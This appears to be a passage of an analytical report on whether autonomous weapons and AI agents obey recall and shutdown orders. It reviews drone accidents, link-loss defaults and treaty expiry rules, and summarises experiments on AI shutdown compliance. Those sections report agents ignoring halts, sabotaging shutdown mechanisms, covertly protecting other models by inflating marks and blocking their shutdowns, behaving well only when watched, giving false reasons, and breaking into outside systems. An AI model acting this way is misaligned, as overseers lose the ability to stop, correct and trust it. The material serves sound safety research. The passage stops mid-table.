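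If this second-hand explanation is right, a message from the crew helped to cause the failure. The flaw fully explains the helicopter's behavior without any aim of avoiding the crew, though someone who saw only the flight path and the command log might suspect resistance, because the helicopter dropped its planned return after the crew sent a command. The Navy developed a software change to correct the flaw. The helicopter also obeyed once the second ground station reached it. Engineers testing a lost-link routine should therefore check that it works when no signals arrive, and also send it commands at awkward moments, including the moment it starts.

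The Register notes that during the flight the helicopter's transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, broadcast the code for lost communications. A simple script can thus meet the reporting half of the repair criterion for corrigible systems without understanding why reporting matters.

### A termination signal that reached the wrong aircraft

On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk stopped flying although its crew wanted it to continue. *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards* (Baker, 1999), an official news release, reports that it crashed about 20 minutes into a flight over the California desert, injuring nobody. The aircraft carried a flight termination system, a stop mechanism that destroys an aircraft before it can endanger people on the ground. According to Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash*, the aircraft was at 41,000 feet when it picked up a test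 of the termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

The stop mechanism worked as designed. Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers* describes how the aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the aircraft had been working normally when it received two commands, one to arm the system and one to destroy the aircraft. Requiring two commands protects against a stray burst of noise, but it didn't help here because the other team was sending the whole sequence.

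The aircraft's altitude made the mix-up possible. Norris, an aviation reporter, writes that the other transmitter was more than 250 kilometres away and quotes the programme manager, Bob Ettinger, as saying that the aircraft was high enough to receive its signal. At 41,000 feet, the curve of the earth blocks a ground transmitter only if it is more than about 460 kilometres away.

According to AP (1999), the Global Hawk had lost the signal from its own base and begun receiving the next strongest one. The rules did not prevent this because they required users to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and the two bases were in different areas (FlightGlobal, 2000).

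Authentication was the step that failed. According to NASA slides on a later termination system, the standard older kind uses three tones in a simple sequence. Such tones carry an instruction but do not identify the sender or the intended aircraft, and Thompson reports that the Global Hawk could not tell the two teams' signals apart. After the crash, the Air Force looked into encrypting these commands.

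The Global Hawk accident was the opposite of Onoda's mistake. He rejected genuine messages because he feared forgeries, while the aircraft accepted a message that its own operators had not sent. A stricter check would have saved the aircraft, but stricter checks also give genuine orders more ways to fail. A test that only counts how often a system stops would miss this fault, because software that stops for anyone with the right tones would score perfectly.

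### Weapons that carry on without a link by design

The Navy and the Air Force treated their lost drones' behaviour as a malfunction. Since about 2024, Ukrainian units have used small attack drones designed to continue the attack without a link. The operator steers the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then follows the target's image and completes the attack even if the signal disappears. The signal is most likely to fail during the final approach, because the drone is then flying low and close to any jammer protecting the target.

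A recall sent after that point may never arrive, but the period is short. If the software takes control one kilometre from the target and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, it will hit 36 seconds later. At the invented revocation rate of 0.02 per hour used earlier, the chance that the unit would cancel its order in that time is about 0.02 per cent, compared with 8 per cent over four hours for the loitering munition.

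The constant rate doesn't fit this situation well, though, because people near the target may react to the drone. A soldier might drop his weapon and raise his hands when he hears it, and the operator might want to spare him just as the video cuts out. The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications would not protect him, because a human has already chosen him as a target.

Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone searches for and selects targets by itself. The drone reportedly carries no external communications hardware. If so, the enemy has no command link to jam, but Russian operators also cannot send the drone an order after takeoff. Many mines and torpedoes have the same limitation.

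A drone launched without a receiver will miss any recall order, whatever its software's aims. Responsibility lies with the people who left out the receiver and those who decided where and for how long the drone should fly. The drone's combat record can't show whether its software would obey a recall, since it never receives one. The reports may not hold for every version, and a single captured drone with a working modem would reopen the question for aircraft built like it.

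### AI agents that went beyond their orders

No comparable field record exists for weapons controlled by AI agents, but agents that work on computers have caused incidents. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents had gone beyond the limits of their tasks, in some cases by breaking into the systems of outside organisations. These agents can plan much better than a Predator's autopilot, and readers can easily mistake the reports for evidence that such agents resist being stopped.

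A weapon exceeds its order when it does something the original instructions did not allow, and it resists when it acts against a later message. Suppose the munition in the ceasefire case flies out of its marked area in hour one and destroys a radar across the border. It has exceeded its order, but nobody has yet tried to recall it, and it might turn for home at once when the recall arrives in hour two. The munition that blocked its return routine stayed inside its area and attacked only permitted targets, but it resisted the one update it received.

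The laboratories describe the break-ins as cases of agents exceeding their orders. The agents crossed boundaries that were supposed to apply from the start of the task. Anthropic's cases arose in misconfigured tests, where an agent may do something its operators never intended without breaking any instruction it was given. A munition would be in the same position if somebody had drawn the boundary in the wrong place on its map.

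Agents that get round a network filter are harder to classify. The filter is a limit set in advance, so evading it exceeds the order. If the agent did so to escape a shutdown command, it was also avoiding an update. Engineers could test for this by repeating the task after telling the agent that nobody would be able to stop it. If it still went round the filter, it probably wanted something on the other side. It would be much more concerning if the agent now left the filter alone, because that would suggest it had originally evaded the filter to avoid being shut down.

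The way an incident ended may also not show whether the agent would have stopped when asked. Staff can contain an agent by cutting its network access or switching off the machine it runs on, and this works equally well in either case. To find out, they would have had to send a stop order first and watch the response, which would have given the agent more time.

If an agent exceeds its orders, that is some evidence that it might also resist a stop order. An agent that treats one boundary as an obstacle to its task may well treat a stop order the same way. But this evidence is indirect, and experimenters can get direct evidence by sending agents stop orders under controlled conditions.

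### Whether any fielded weapon has resisted a recall

There appears to be no public report of a fielded weapon that received a recall order, understood it and worked against it. The most widely repeated story of this kind is Colonel Hamilton's, about a drone that attacked its operator, and he has said it was a thought experiment.

This absence is weaker evidence because the public record is incomplete. Drone Wars lists 53 crashes for 2009 and 2010, attributing eight to a lost link and giving no cause for twenty. The Washington Post found 18 crashes for which the military had classified what happened and in which country. For another 224, in which the damage was less severe, officials withheld even the dates and locations. The records the newspaper obtained also left out the CIA's drones. These gaps exist even in the United States, where journalists can demand documents under a freedom of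 information law and sometimes get them.

Investigators with full access can also lack the evidence to explain a loss. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009), a Predator that vanished on 13 May 2009 had lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the crew. Searchers never found the aircraft. Another Predator disappeared in September 2017, and U.S. Air Force investigators concluded that the crew had lost the link and could not restore it "for unknown reasons". For a remotely piloted aircraft with a scripted default, a technical fault is by far the most likely explanation. If an aircraft with a planning controller vanished in the same way, the same finding would fit a technical fault and a planner that had switched off its own radio equally well.

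The main weakness of the record is that few of the weapons in it could have resisted a recall order. American military drones had flown more than four million hours by the time of the Washington Post investigation, but with remote pilots and simple programmed defaults. Those hours provide good evidence about radio links but almost none about learned planners.

A record with no resisted recalls would only put an upper limit on how often weapons resist. If weapons resist a fraction p of the genuine recalls that reach them, the chance of seeing no resistance in n recalls is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

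| Genuine recalls received by weapons that can plan | Share of resistance that investigators would recognise | Highest rate of resistance compatible with no known case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 26% |
| 300 | All | 1% |
| 300 | One case in ten | 10% |

Nobody has published the number of such recalls, and it may be close to zero. If it is zero, the record is compatible with any failure rate.

A dramatic case might well have become public. Details of the Reaper's last flight came out within a year through leaked documents, and newspapers reported the Fire Scout's flight within weeks. Both aircraft had flown where they should not have, in front of many witnesses. The resisting munition in the ceasefire case would attract much less attention, because it destroys a permitted target inside its area and within its six hours, and the unit reports only a steering fault.

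## What experiments on AI agents show

An experimenter who sends a stop order to an AI agent can read exactly what the agent received and what it did next, whereas accident investigators usually cannot. The agents in these experiments are language models that issue a command to a computer, read the result and choose the next command. An agent that fails to stop may have overlooked the order, misunderstood it, disbelieved it, put the task ahead of it or worked against it.

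### A halt during a server check

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, a study from June 2026, tested agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. The agents had to do a short, harmless health check of a server, reporting its disk use, memory, load and busiest processes. In some runs, a notice partway through told any automated agent to stop, issue no further commands and report back. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of these runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

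| Where the halt appeared | Runs | Stopped | Mentioned the halt | Further commands (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the command output | 20 | 0 | 0 | About 2.5 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 | 0 | 20 | About 2.5 |
| No halt sent | 20 | All finished the task | – | – |

The agents that received the halt as a message had clearly seen it, because they mentioned it, sometimes with an apology, after running the remaining commands and writing their summary. This looks like an outranked update, because the agents put the task first and did nothing to weaken the halt. According to the study, an agent that finishes two harmless commands and then reports may be winding up its work, but the study's yes-or-no measure of stopping cannot distinguish this from defiance. The same measure would give a munition that finished a turn before flying home the same score as one that first attacked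 a radar.

The agents seem to have overlooked the halt notice when it was in the command output, but the evidence for this is weaker. An agent could have read the notice, decided that it did not come from its operator, and left it out of the summary. Nobody had told the agents that the server was allowed to stop them.

GPT-4o-mini did obey a server notice in another of the study's experiments. When a login notice told automated agents to keep out, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15. Agents may be more likely to decline a task than to abandon one, or they may give more attention to a login notice than to a line at the end of some memory figures. The comparison can't separate these explanations. In a smaller test, the experimenters told GPT-4o that the server's owner had authorised the check, and it ignored the login notice in four of five runs. It put the owner's permission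 above the notice, which the study calls arguably correct.

The experimenters repeated the command-output test with a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stopped in 16 of 20 runs and mentioned the halt in 19, so it apparently noticed the order and carried on in three. With so few runs, its true stopping rate could be from 56 to 94 per cent. GPT-4o-mini again did neither in any of its 20 runs. So not every agent overlooks a halt order in command output. On a separate simulated task, Gemini stopped in all 20 runs, while five other models each stopped in zero to five of theirs.

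The experimenters first identified mentions of a halt by searching the agents' reports for several keywords, including "recuse". The search wrongly flagged a run in which nobody had sent a halt, because the test account's name contained that word. An investigator who relies on a munition's log could similarly mistake a misfiled receipt for evidence that the munition had received a recall order.

### When the agent can check who sent the order

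In the server check, an agent could not find out whether the halt was genuine. ShutdownMod, an October 2026 study by Biyani and colleagues, included a signature check, which makes disbelief easier to identify. They tested seven models on recorded work of three kinds: fixing software bugs, carrying out command-line tasks and helping developers in real sessions. They used 50 tasks or sessions of each kind and inserted six differently worded stop requests at ten points in each task or session, for a planned total of 63,000 tests. An agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or check the signature first.

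Agents failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 per cent of the command-line tests and 1.4 per cent of the developer sessions. The table shows the reasons the agents gave, as percentages of the failures that the researchers could label. The last column shows where the order failed, assuming the stated reason was true.

| Stated reason | Bug fixing | Command line | Developer sessions | Type of failure |
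|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 | Disbelieved |
| The signature is invalid | 2.4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | Disbelieved |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 | Outranked |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 | Outranked |
| The message is a deadline, or irrelevant | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Misunderstood |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses to postpone | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 | Unclear |
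| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 | Unknown |
| Other | 4.8 | 8.2 | 12.4 | Unknown |

Few agents misunderstood the request, probably because "stop" is a simple order. Updates that change a task are harder to follow. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, built on six models, whose users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or gave answers that did not fit the new goal. A munition might likewise accept an order to spare the northern half of its area but apply it to the wrong half.

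No row in the table describes opposition, but ShutdownMod was not built to detect it. The experimenters blocked the agents' task commands, so an agent had no working stop mechanism to interfere with. An agent that refused was disobeying openly. Postponement was one of the options, so an agent that chose it may have thought a delay was allowed. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown.

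Agents' reasons for not stopping depended on how the request was worded. On command-line tasks, when agents were told that a production system was down and that they had to free up resources, 71 per cent of those that did not stop called the message suspicious. When the message was a scheduler's notice of a routine shutdown, the most common reason, given by 48 per cent, was that the task came first. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop for 27 per cent of the production-incident messages but only 2 per cent of the messages cancelling its task. An average over all six messages would hide these differences.

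Failure rates also depended on when the request arrived. Qwen's rate on command-line tasks fell from 22 per cent in the first tenth of the recorded work to 3 per cent in the last, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate on bug fixes rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. Across all the models, agents fixing bugs claimed more often towards the end that they were nearly finished. Testers who sent every recall at the start of a munition's flight would miss a tendency like DeepSeek's to fail more often later.

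### How much the signature check helped

On command-line tasks, Qwen failed to stop in 1.8 per cent of the tests in which it had confirmed the signature and in 29 per cent of the others. But the agents chose whether to check, and those that did may already have been more likely to obey.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the same requests without a signature check. On command-line tasks, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 was zero with the check and 23 per cent without it. DeepSeek's was 8.5 per cent with the check and 6.7 per cent without it. These figures are not quite comparable, because the researchers counted replies that registered no decision as failures in the runs without the check, but put most such replies in a separate category in the main runs.

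Explicit stops are a fairer comparison.

| Model, on command-line tasks | Stopped, with signature check | Stopped, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 94% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 74% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72% | 93% |

DeepSeek stopped much less often when it could check the signature. In a fifth of those tests, it neither registered a decision to stop nor clearly continued, possibly because the required reply format interfered. A new safeguard can therefore introduce a new failure. The runs without a signature check also left out the reminder to verify and the details of the trusted operator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of authentication.

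### Whether stated reasons can be trusted

Some of the reasons the agents gave were false. In 4.7 per cent of the labelled failures in developer sessions, the agent said that the signature was invalid or that it could not authenticate the request. All the signatures were valid, and the records show either a successful check or no check. The agents may have invented the result or confused a check they had not made with one that failed.

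*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested this by giving 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints that favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint between 40 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

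In a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time in their working notes, but only 28.6 per cent of the time in their answers to the user. If stop orders work like hints, which nobody has established, an experimenter who reads only an agent's final message will often conclude that the agent overlooked an order when it actually disregarded it. The labels are also uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and Biyani and colleagues relied on a single AI model for their labels.

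Stated reasons are still useful as hypotheses. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length generally describe their reasoning more accurately than other models, though not perfectly. *Position* (2026) describes how to test a model's explanation by changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. If an agent's stated reason for not stopping is that the stop request looks suspicious, the experimenter can replay the same moment with the request's signature already confirmed. If the agent then stops, its explanation gains support. If it continues and now gives the reason that the work is nearly finished, suspicion was at most part of the reason.

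### Unclear instructions or self-preservation

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind used a similar approach to investigate whether self-preservation explained Palisade Research's finding that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* reports that Palisade's work covered more than 100,000 trials, and that models sabotaged the mechanism in up to 97 per cent of cases even when the instructions told them to allow the shutdown. By the interference test, this is active resistance, whatever the reason for it.

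The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down. Complying meant making that request immediately, before it could submit any answers. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
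|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes with the clearer instructions. The DeepMind researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance in this setting better than a survival drive did.

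The 7 per cent figure makes Gemini look more resistant than it was. The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to submit the answers early or looking round the system before complying. They also counted it as a failure when Gemini stopped issuing commands, which it sometimes did, apparently to accept the shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore also told the model to keep requesting problems. Some of the improvement from 84 to 100 per cent may be due to that addition rather than to the change in priority.

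Gemini may also have failed to comply partly because it doubted that the shutdown message was real. When the instructions gave no advance notice of a shutdown, its written reasoning considered whether the message was part of the puzzle in a third of the failures. When the instructions did mention a shutdown, there were fewer failures, but the share rose to 89 per cent. So in a single test, the model misunderstood shutdown orders, doubted them and ranked them below the task.

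One critic objected that the original instruction was already clear. A pupil who is told to do a maths quiz, and to give up the pen if someone comes to take it, would be unlikely to hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. A player who reaches for a key and hears that taking it will end the game early may well assume that the announcement is part of the game. Very easy maths problems followed by a dramatic warning could have looked to Gemini like that kind of puzzle.

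The reply explains why Gemini might have doubted the warning, but the instruction was still clear that the model must allow the shutdown. A weapon's controller could also doubt a genuine order for this reason, especially if it had been trained mostly in simulated exercises.

Another critic accepted the results but not the conclusion, arguing that the model still worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and complied only because it gave more weight to an explicit instruction. The critic added that designers cannot write such an instruction for every kind of misbehaviour. The researchers replied that a goal that comes from the prompt, and that one more sentence in the prompt can override, is much less worrying than a goal the model carries from one situation to the next.

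Both sides can explain the numbers in the table. They disagree about what would happen if the competing goal came from training, as a munition's probably would. Engineers could test this by training a controller to destroy radars, adding a rule that recalls take priority, and checking whether the controller follows the rule.

The condition in which the shutdown came after the task does not apply to a loitering munition, because any recall would interrupt unfinished work. By the calculation used for the accident record, a run of 1,000 episodes without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent. Palisade's clarified instructions also reduced resistance without eliminating it, and they worked less well than the DeepMind researchers' wording when those researchers tested them.

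### Models that protected other models

If resistance came only from a drive to finish the task, it should disappear when finishing the task leads to a shutdown. Computer scientists at Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz created this situation in 2026 by testing seven models at a fictional company, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* for Fortune. Each model had to assess another model's work or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would result in the other model's shutdown.

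All seven models protected the other model in a significant share of runs without being asked. Some gave it higher marks than it deserved, some interfered with its shutdown, and some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. They protected even models they had worked badly with, but protected trusted partners more often. Knowing about another model also made most of them more likely to resist their own shutdown.

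Covert interference of this kind is opposition, because the models had learned from documents what would happen to the other model and acted to prevent it. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the work openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. A refusal leaves the operator free to carry out the shutdown another way. In some cases Haiku also tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. This is harder to classify, because honest advice and manipulation can both prevent an order from being sent.

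Kahn also cites March 2026 research from Google DeepMind that traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The experiment's design supports her even more strongly. A model that put its task first would have let the shutdown happen, so something else outweighed the task.

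The researchers do not know what caused the behaviour. The models may have been playing a role, imitating stories in their training data or applying a rule against causing harm too broadly. They may also have had a real motive to preserve other models. Adding an instruction that ranks the shutdown first, like the one in the Gemini test, would show whether this behaviour stops as easily.

The finding matters even for a munition that would never resist its own recall, because autonomous weapons may depend on each other for messages. Suppose one munition relays orders to a second that is out of radio range, and withholds a recall order to protect it. The second munition attacks because it never received the order. Its uninformed persistence is the result of the relay's active resistance. An investigator who examined only the second munition would conclude that the radio link had failed.

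### What the tests leave open about weapons

None of these experiments measures how often a jammed weapon would miss a recall, because the experimenters put every order into the text the agent read. They also leave out physical momentum, since an agent does nothing between messages, while a diving munition keeps moving.

The percentages from these experiments can't be used to predict how a weapon would behave. On the same server check, one language model stopped in 80 per cent of runs and another in none, so we couldn't predict a third model's behaviour from either figure. A controller trained to fly and find radars may differ from all of them and may not use language. The experiments do show that software can carry on after receiving a clear order to stop, for several reasons, including that it opposes the order.

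An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two outside AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 for bug fixes and 0.98 for command-line tasks. Developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. Some agents still failed to stop in the developer sessions, so the failures do not seem to depend on the test being obvious. But the agents may have judged the sessions differently from the outside models. The agents also got their goals from their instructions, so the results do not show how they would act on a goal acquired in training.

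### Varying delivery, authentication and priority independently

The server check varied how the halt arrived, the Gemini test mainly varied which instruction came first, and ShutdownMod's two sets of runs varied the signature check along with other details. The models and tasks also differed, so nobody can combine the results to learn how the three factors interact.

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the chosen factors, could help distinguish missed recall orders from resisted ones. The order would arrive either prominently or buried in other data. The agent would either be able to confirm the sender or not. Its instructions would either rank a recall above the mission or leave the ranking unstated. Experimenters would run all eight combinations on the same missions with the same agent. For a munition in a simulator, they could add runs in which a jammer blocks the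 order completely.

| Why the agent did not stop | What should make it stop |
|---|---|
| It overlooked the order | Delivering the order prominently |
| It disbelieved the order | Letting it confirm the sender |
| It ranked the mission higher | Stating that a recall takes priority |
| It misunderstood the order | Rewording the order |
| It opposed the order | Possibly none of these |

Testing one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose an agent ignores recall orders both because it doubts unsigned orders and because it puts the mission first. It would still never stop if the experimenter only added a signature check, or only told it that a recall order takes priority over the mission. An experimenter who tried each change separately would conclude that neither works, although the two together might make the agent stop every time.

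An agent that carries on when the recall order is prominent, confirmed and given top priority has either misunderstood the order or opposed it. Experimenters can check for misunderstanding by rewording the order and asking the agent to restate it. To detect opposition directly, they can give the agent a simulated action that would weaken a recall and record whether it takes it. They should then repeat the run with no recall possible, as the interference test requires.

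*SchemeArena* (2026) tested, factor by factor, what affects scheming, in which an agent pursues a hidden goal while appearing to comply. Adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming among five agents. Some models schemed more when the monitor watched only their actions, so experimenters testing recall should keep the monitoring constant. They should also record both reasoning and actions, because agents sometimes reasoned about scheming without doing it, or schemed without any sign of it in their reasoning.

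Some of the orders should be forgeries, to catch an agent that, like the Global Hawk, stops no matter who sends the order. Testing 300 genuine orders in each of the eight combinations would take 2,400 runs per model, compared with about 9,000 in ShutdownMod. If the agent obeyed all 300 in a combination, that would be enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent. Runs based on the same mission tend to succeed or fail together, so the 300 should come from many different missions.

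## Remedies for orders that do not arrive

Unlike the experimenters in the last section, a unit whose munition is flying near a jammer cannot make sure that its order is received. Relay aircraft, directional antennas and radios that hop between frequencies make reception more likely, but a strong enough jammer close to the munition will defeat them. Somebody therefore has to decide before launch what the munition will do if it receives no signal.

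### Defaults for a lost link

A link-loss default is a routine that starts automatically once the weapon has received no valid signal for a set time. Without the delay, brief breaks in the signal would end most missions early. The table applies the usual defaults to the jammed munition in the ceasefire case.

| Default | What the munition does | The radar in hour four | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
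| Return | Flies a stored route home | Survives | Anyone with a jammer can end the mission |
| Loiter | Circles without attacking until the link returns | Survives while the jamming lasts | Burns fuel and gives gunners a predictable target |
| Land | Comes down at a stored or nearby site | Survives | The enemy may capture it |
| Disarm | Makes its warhead safe | Survives | The unit may lose the munition for nothing |
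| Continue against chosen targets | Attacks only what an operator has already picked out | Survives unless an operator had picked it | The operator cannot spare a target after picking it |
| Continue the mission | Attacks anything its orders allow | Destroyed | A recall has no effect |

Designers often program several default actions to run in sequence. The Reaper, for example, is programmed to circle before heading for base, so that a brief fault has time to clear. A munition that returns should also disarm on the way, since friendly troops will be waiting where it lands. On models that allow this, the fuze disarms the munition by moving a barrier between the detonator and the main charge.

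Flying home works only if the aircraft can navigate there correctly. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, largely intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that his colleagues had jammed its command link, which switched it to autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite-navigation signals so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nobody has settled the matter in public. Whether or not the claim is true, an enemy who knows an aircraft's default response can trigger it by jamming and then exploit what the aircraft does next.

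The Ukrainian drones described earlier continue by default against targets already chosen. This limits the effect of a missed recall to things a human has already looked at. But when a munition searches a wide area for hours, its operator may not have chosen a target before the link fails, and the default then amounts to standing down.

Any default has to work while other things are going wrong. The Fire Scout abandoned its return, and the Predator that crashed in 2017 never began its emergency route. If the link fails on one flight in ten, and the default fails on one in fifty of those flights, two flights in a thousand will end with the aircraft out of contact and off its planned route. The real figure could be higher, because one power fault can cause both failures. Engineers can reduce that risk by giving the default routine its own battery and processor.

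### Authority that runs out

A weapon's authority to attack can be set to expire, so that it ends without any message. The oldest treaty rules of this kind cover naval weapons. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 went on sinking neutral ships after the fighting had ended, and the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed.

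The one-hour limit for drifting mines runs from the loss of control. If the munition in the ceasefire case had followed the same rule, its authority would have ended by hour three at the latest, an hour before it found the radar. The limit in its orders ran from launch, regardless of when it lost contact.

Later rules for land mines set maximum failure rates. Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two features together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days. If the two features fail independently, a self-destruct mechanism that only just meets the 10 per cent limit needs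 a backup that fails at most 1 per cent of the time.

The protocol's example of a deactivating component is a battery that runs down. This is more dependable than a software clock, which may stop or reset, because a mine that needs electricity to explode cannot work with a flat battery. A loitering munition is similarly limited by its fuel, but one with nine hours of fuel could keep flying for about seven hours after a ceasefire that began in hour two.

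Expiry by area is less dependable. A munition can stop attacking when it leaves a set area, but it has to know its own position, and an enemy can mislead it by falsifying its navigation signals. Expiry by event requires the munition to sense the event, which is easy to do mechanically for a broken mooring but not for the end of a war.

The main drawback of expiry is that somebody must choose the time limit in advance. American scatterable mines such as the Gator offer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. A commander who picks 4 hours may have to lay the field again the same evening, and one who picks 15 days may need to send friendly troops across it on the third day. The break-even calculation given earlier can guide the choice, but it is only as accurate as its inputs. An enemy who learns the limit can also wait until it passes.

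Renewal makes a short limit more practical. Instead of granting six hours of authority at once, the unit could grant the munition one hour and send a signed renewal every ten minutes, each of which restores the full hour. To end the mission, the unit stops sending renewals. If each renewal has an even chance of getting through, six in a row will fail about once in 64 times, so ordinary interference will seldom end a valid mission early. With two hours of authority, twelve in a row would have to fail, which happens about once in 4,000 times. A jammer that blocks everything will still end the mission, after one hour or after two. A longer grant therefore lets the mission survive more jamming, but it also lets the munition go on attacking for longer after a recall it did not receive.

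### Go orders for bombers, and missiles without a recall

Under positive control, an attack goes ahead only if an order to proceed arrives. During the Cold War, this allowed the US Strategic Air Command to send nuclear bombers towards the Soviet Union before anyone had decided to attack. Each crew flew to an assigned point outside Soviet airspace and had to turn back there unless it received a coded order to proceed, even if the order was missing because the radio had failed.

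The drawback is that a lost message now cancels a valid mission. For example, a unit might have a 10 per cent chance of cancelling its munition's mission, and a link that delivers 70 per cent of messages.

| Arrangement | Forbidden strike | Valid mission abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack unless a recall arrives | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | 0% |
| Attack only if a go order arrives | 0% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |

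Positive control prevents three forbidden strikes for every 27 valid missions it stops, so it is worth having only if a forbidden strike does more than nine times as much harm as a valid one does good. Improving the link to 90 per cent lowers the figures to 1 and 9 per cent, but the ratio is still nine. A better radio therefore makes both arrangements safer, but the choice between them still depends on the stakes and on how likely a cancellation is. For a nuclear bomber, the harm of a mistaken attack was so great that turning back was the only sensible default.

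The calculation assumes that a go order and a recall are equally likely to get through, but a thinking enemy will make the odds unequal. A side under attack wants to block go orders but should want recalls to arrive, so positive control gives it more reason to jam. In the ceasefire case, if the jammer's crew had known that a recall was on its way, they would have protected their own radar by switching the jammer off.

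Positive control also protects only up to the control point. Once a bomber had received its go order and flown past that point, stopping it depended on a recall arriving, as with any other weapon on a mission. Planners could shorten the rest of the flight by moving the point closer to the target, but the crew would then be waiting for their order within range of more jammers and air defences.

An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and American crews cannot recall or destroy one after launch. But missiles on test flights carry a radio-controlled charge that safety officers can set off if the missile strays. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed putting a coded version of this device on armed missiles, mainly to destroy missiles launched by accident or without authorisation.

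The objection was that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy an entire salvo in flight. Designers would also have to decide where to put the receiver. The rocket motors burn for only a few minutes before the warheads separate and coast, so a receiver on the booster would give leaders very little time to discover a mistake. A receiver on each warhead would give them longer, but it would add weight, and each extra receiver would increase the chance of one being triggered wrongly.

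A destruct signal has to be received to work, so it cannot stop a missile that is out of contact. It does provide a way to stop a weapon that otherwise has none. Similarly, fitting a receiver to the drones launched without one would give a recall order some chance of arriving, but it would also give the enemy a link to attack.

### Permissions that shrink at once and return slowly

The remedies so far treat authority as something the weapon either has or lacks. In an August 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, independent researcher Burak Oktenli suggests withdrawing it in parts. He focuses on a weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. Permissions to navigate, to track a target and to attack it can each depend on different evidence, such as a reliable position,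 sensors that agree with each other, or contact with an operator. When a piece of required evidence fails, the weapon should lose only the actions that depend on it.

Most of Oktenli's argument concerns how a weapon regains a permission. If the software restores permission as soon as the evidence improves, a single clean reading is enough to let the weapon attack. He proposes an asymmetric rule, "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Under this rule, permission returns only after good evidence has lasted for some time, independent sensors have confirmed it, or an operator has given fresh input.

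Engineers use the same idea, called hysteresis, in thermostats. A heater that switches on below 18 degrees and off above 20 will not flick on and off as the temperature hovers around one value. Without a similar gap, a weapon whose evidence hovers around a threshold may switch repeatedly between being allowed and forbidden to attack.

The timeline below adapts his example of a loitering munition. The times are invented, and so is the rule that the munition regains permission to attack only after its link, position and target track have all stayed good for two minutes.

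| Time | Event | If permission returns at once | Under the two-minute rule |
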